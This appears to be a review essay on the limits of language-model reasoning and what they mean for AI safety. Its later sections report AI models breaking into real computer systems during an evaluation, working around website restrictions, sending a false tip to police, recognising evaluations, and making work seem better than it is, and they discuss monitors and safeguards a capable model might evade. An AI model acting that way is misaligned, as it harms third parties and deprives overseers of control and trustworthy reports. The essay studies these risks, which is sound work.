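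*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* asks whether training on reasoning traces generalizes out of distribution. The traces in this experiment were the model's own, but the result suggests that such training can generalize to longer problems of the same kind if the mixture is right. The experiment didn't test whether it generalizes to other kinds of problems.

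Many models still get worse as their chains get longer. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in four open models of up to about eight billion parameters and traced most of the errors to a few types. On a parity problem told as a story with 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. Some attention heads (the separate units in each attention layer) favored the wrong token while others supported the right one. Switching off harmful heads at exactly the points where errors occurred raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks from 41.7% to 61.3%. For the steps this corrected, the information needed was evidently already in the model. The gain was only 6.8 points with an automatic detector, which had to guess where the errors were.

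### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known test of long chains is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple that tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

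On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. They were more accurate on medium-sized puzzles, but both groups' accuracy fell to zero on the largest ones. As they neared that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

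Compounding errors can explain part of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023, and each extra disk roughly doubles that number. If a model makes errors at a constant rate per move, each extra disk roughly squares its chance of a perfect solution. An accuracy of 80% would fall to 64%, then 41%, 17% and 3%, which would look like a sudden collapse on a graph. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet went wrong before the 50th move with twelve.

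*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, argued that the tests had failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing". At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

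Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat with *k* seats is enough only if *k* is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2*k* − 1. Apple's larger puzzles had three-seat boats, which can carry at most five pairs across, but Apple tested the models on six or more pairs and counted every failure against them.

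In a November 2025 revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion, and their position on the token limit is the stronger one. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solutions take 127 and 255 moves and fit easily within the limit. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early even though they had tokens left. But with eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40, and a model that is only abbreviating a correct solution shouldn't make a wrong move so soon.

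Lawsen's programs show that the models knew the method, which is unsurprising for a standard textbook exercise. The models had trouble carrying it out, which would also explain why it didn't help when Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt. Providing the algorithm didn't help with the checkers puzzle either, where the algorithm is less familiar.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar decline in puzzles about rearranging items. GPT-4o, an older model that isn't trained to reason at length, solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed 30. If its error rate per move had stayed constant, it would have solved about 47% of the longer puzzles. Guo and colleagues think that attention loses track of the state as the chain grows, but the longer puzzles also required more searching for the right moves. Across twelve models,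 accuracy was 17 to 42% with written steps alone and 76 to 94% with tools such as a program interpreter. Further training on solutions of the best length raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, which they take as a sign of an architectural limit. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from one training recipe, since Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the choice of training problems can determine whether training succeeds.

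The River Crossing results are harder to explain by the length of the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs of actors and agents, which takes 11. Lawsen attributes gaps of this kind to search, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles offer many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few worked solutions to River Crossing, since larger versions are probably rare on the web. Testing models on a newly invented puzzle that needs little search would help separate the two explanations, because only the second predicts that they would struggle.

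## How weak and strong reasoning each create safety risks

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* argues briefly that reasoning matters to safety. A model that can't reason robustly in new situations may act unsafely in them, but robust reasoning may also let a misaligned model do harm competently. To judge the risk from language models, people therefore need to know which of the models' limits will last.

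Anwar and colleagues call a model aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned model can still be unsafe because it may misunderstand a situation. Better reasoning should make an aligned model safer, but it may make a misaligned one more dangerous.

### Mistakes in unfamiliar situations

Suppose a company asks a model to delete its test databases, and the model has learned to recognize them by the letters "test" in their names. This heuristic works until someone creates a database called "contest_results". The model then destroys real data while trying to do what the company asked. If it could only recommend deletions, the same mistake would probably do no harm, so the danger also depends on how much people let the model do.

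Today's best models still fail on simple questions, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, which show whether a model that gets one right can also answer the others.

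The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random has a 0.97^4, or 89%, chance of getting four answers in a row right, so the best models' lower score mostly reflects how a 3% error rate adds up when every answer must be right. Some weaker models were far less consistent. One gave at least one right answer in nearly every group but was consistently right in only about 19% of them.

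Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions from a starting question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of easy ones.

Many of the errors may also not be errors of reasoning. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less on visual perception than on text. Similarly, a driver who misreads a road sign can take the wrong exit even if their reasoning is sound. If the 73% also holds for the five best models, they made other kinds of error on only about 1% of the questions, or fewer. A delivery robot that fails to see someone endangers them whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy, since more training in reasoning probably won't improve the robot's vision.

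*Humanity's First Exam* reveals little about how models handle unfamiliar situations, because its questions are new but ordinary. Longer and less well-defined work is a better test. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried before could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. These mistakes look much more like failures of reasoning than mistakes on the exam do. Along with the tests that change familiar problems, they suggest that even strong models still reason unreliably when a situation is new.

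Such errors do more harm when nobody catches them, and catching them may be getting harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. This is one user's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, mistakes could become rarer but more dangerous.

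### Doing harm competently

In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score at launch was about 5%. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

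The 97.6% figure does not measure reasoning in general, because of the special training in mathematics that Anwar and colleagues warned about. Two months later, the best models still failed questions about everyday pictures.

The warning matters less for predicting which limits will last. Anwar and colleagues count a limit as transient if targeted training can remove it, so the weakness in advanced mathematics was transient even if the training that removed it was narrow. Developers could presumably train away weaknesses in other skills where a program can check the results, including dangerous ones such as breaking into computers.

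Models have already shown some competence of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in another organization's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can do this without aiming at harm if it is good at its task and fails to stop where its developer would want it to.

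Strong reasoning might also make models behave better, which would weaken the case that it is dangerous. A model that understands why a rule exists could apply it to cases its trainers never thought of, much as someone who understands carrying can add numbers of any length. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found some support for this in experiments on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it intends Claude to have. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not in separate audits.

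This resembles the difference between rules and heuristics in arithmetic. Training on cases similar to the test taught the model to pass it, while training on giving advice seems to have taught it something more general. But Kutasov and colleagues varied the models' training data, not their reasoning ability, so the experiments don't show that better reasoners behave better.

Others at Anthropic are less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when they trained on cases like the test, so the two accounts are compatible. But Lindsey's account suggests that alignment training does not yet usually generalize well.

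Prospects look better for problems that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used in their search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already had public benchmarks for these failures, and the approach would miss a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

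These results are consistent with Anwar and colleagues' claim, which is only that strong reasoning is dangerous *if* a model is misaligned. The experiments bear on how likely misalignment is. Greater ability doesn't seem to prevent it, since a 2022 study cited in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* found that larger models were more likely to echo the user's political views. A better reasoner can also think of better excuses, and may be better at recognizing a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may know they are being evaluated more often than the company believes.

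### A false tip to the police

It can be hard to tell whether a failure came from weak reasoning or from misalignment. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved crimes to a police website, and the tip was marked as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

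Poor judgment alone could explain the tip. The model may have thought the website was part of an exercise, or failed to consider that a real person might read what it sent. In either case, it would have been trying to do what its developer wanted but misunderstood the situation. Or it may have had good reason to think the website was real and sent the tip anyway to complete its task. That would be misalignment, even if the model wasn't trying to mislead the police.

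Researchers could separate these explanations as they do in arithmetic, by changing the situation while keeping the task the same. If the model stops once someone tells it plainly that the website is real, it had probably misjudged its situation. If it carries on, a better understanding of the situation would not have helped. Its chain of thought might also offer an unreliable clue.

Both explanations could be true at once. A model engaged in motivated reasoning might conclude that a website must be fake because that conclusion lets it finish the job. Its pursuit of the task would then have produced the mistake. Anthropic's diagnosis of the hacking incidents is close to this, though its account has varied. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress that the incidents were a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence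 of misaligned goals", and later walked this back.

A model that works around a restriction has probably registered it in some way, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all the cases in Anthropic's October report. It would help to know whether Haiku 4.5 had got past a restriction before sending the false tip, because poor judgment and misalignment need different remedies. Better reasoning would help with poor judgment, but it would also make a misaligned model better at getting around restrictions.

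### When a limit stops protecting people

Models' limited capabilities currently seem to provide much of the protection against misalignment. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

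The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a judgment can become outdated. A model causes a catastrophe through misalignment only if it is misaligned, it is capable of doing enormous harm, and the safeguards fail to stop it. If the probabilities are 10%, 1% and 50%, each assuming the ones before, the overall risk is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a new model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, instead of 1%, the risk rises to 2.5%, or one in 40, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards work as well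 as before. The risk might well be higher still, since a more capable model should be better at evading the safeguards.

If reasoning ability levels off, as on one of the two curves Anwar and colleagues sketched, a low rating based on weak capabilities could hold for years. Recent ratings don't suggest that reasoning ability has levelled off. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low", a step below the 2026 rating. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

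A limit can also disappear quickly. Arora and Goyal (2023) and Okawa and colleagues (2023), whose work Anwar and colleagues discuss, showed that an ability made up of several skills can seem to appear suddenly even if each skill improves smoothly, because the success rates multiply. If a task requires 20 skills and a model performs each one correctly 80% of the time, it will complete the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per skill, it will succeed 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Someone who tests the model at 80% per skill could easily conclude that the task is far beyond it. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

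Companies that test every new model before using it might not need to know which limits will last, provided the tests can show what a model is unable to do. METR's tests of Mythos 5 could not show this, because the model did too well on the 38 tasks for METR to put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Testing each model as it arrives also gives little advance warning, and good safeguards may take longer to build than the next model does.

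A permanent limit would be much more useful for safety. If no model could ever make a complicated plan without writing it down, people could always look for the plan in its chain of thought. But the limits proved for transformers apply only to a single pass, and models can get around them with written steps or outside tools. The UK AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which suggests that the practical limit on unwritten reasoning is rising. Theorists have not yet found a lasting limit on reasoning that would keep a misaligned model harmless.
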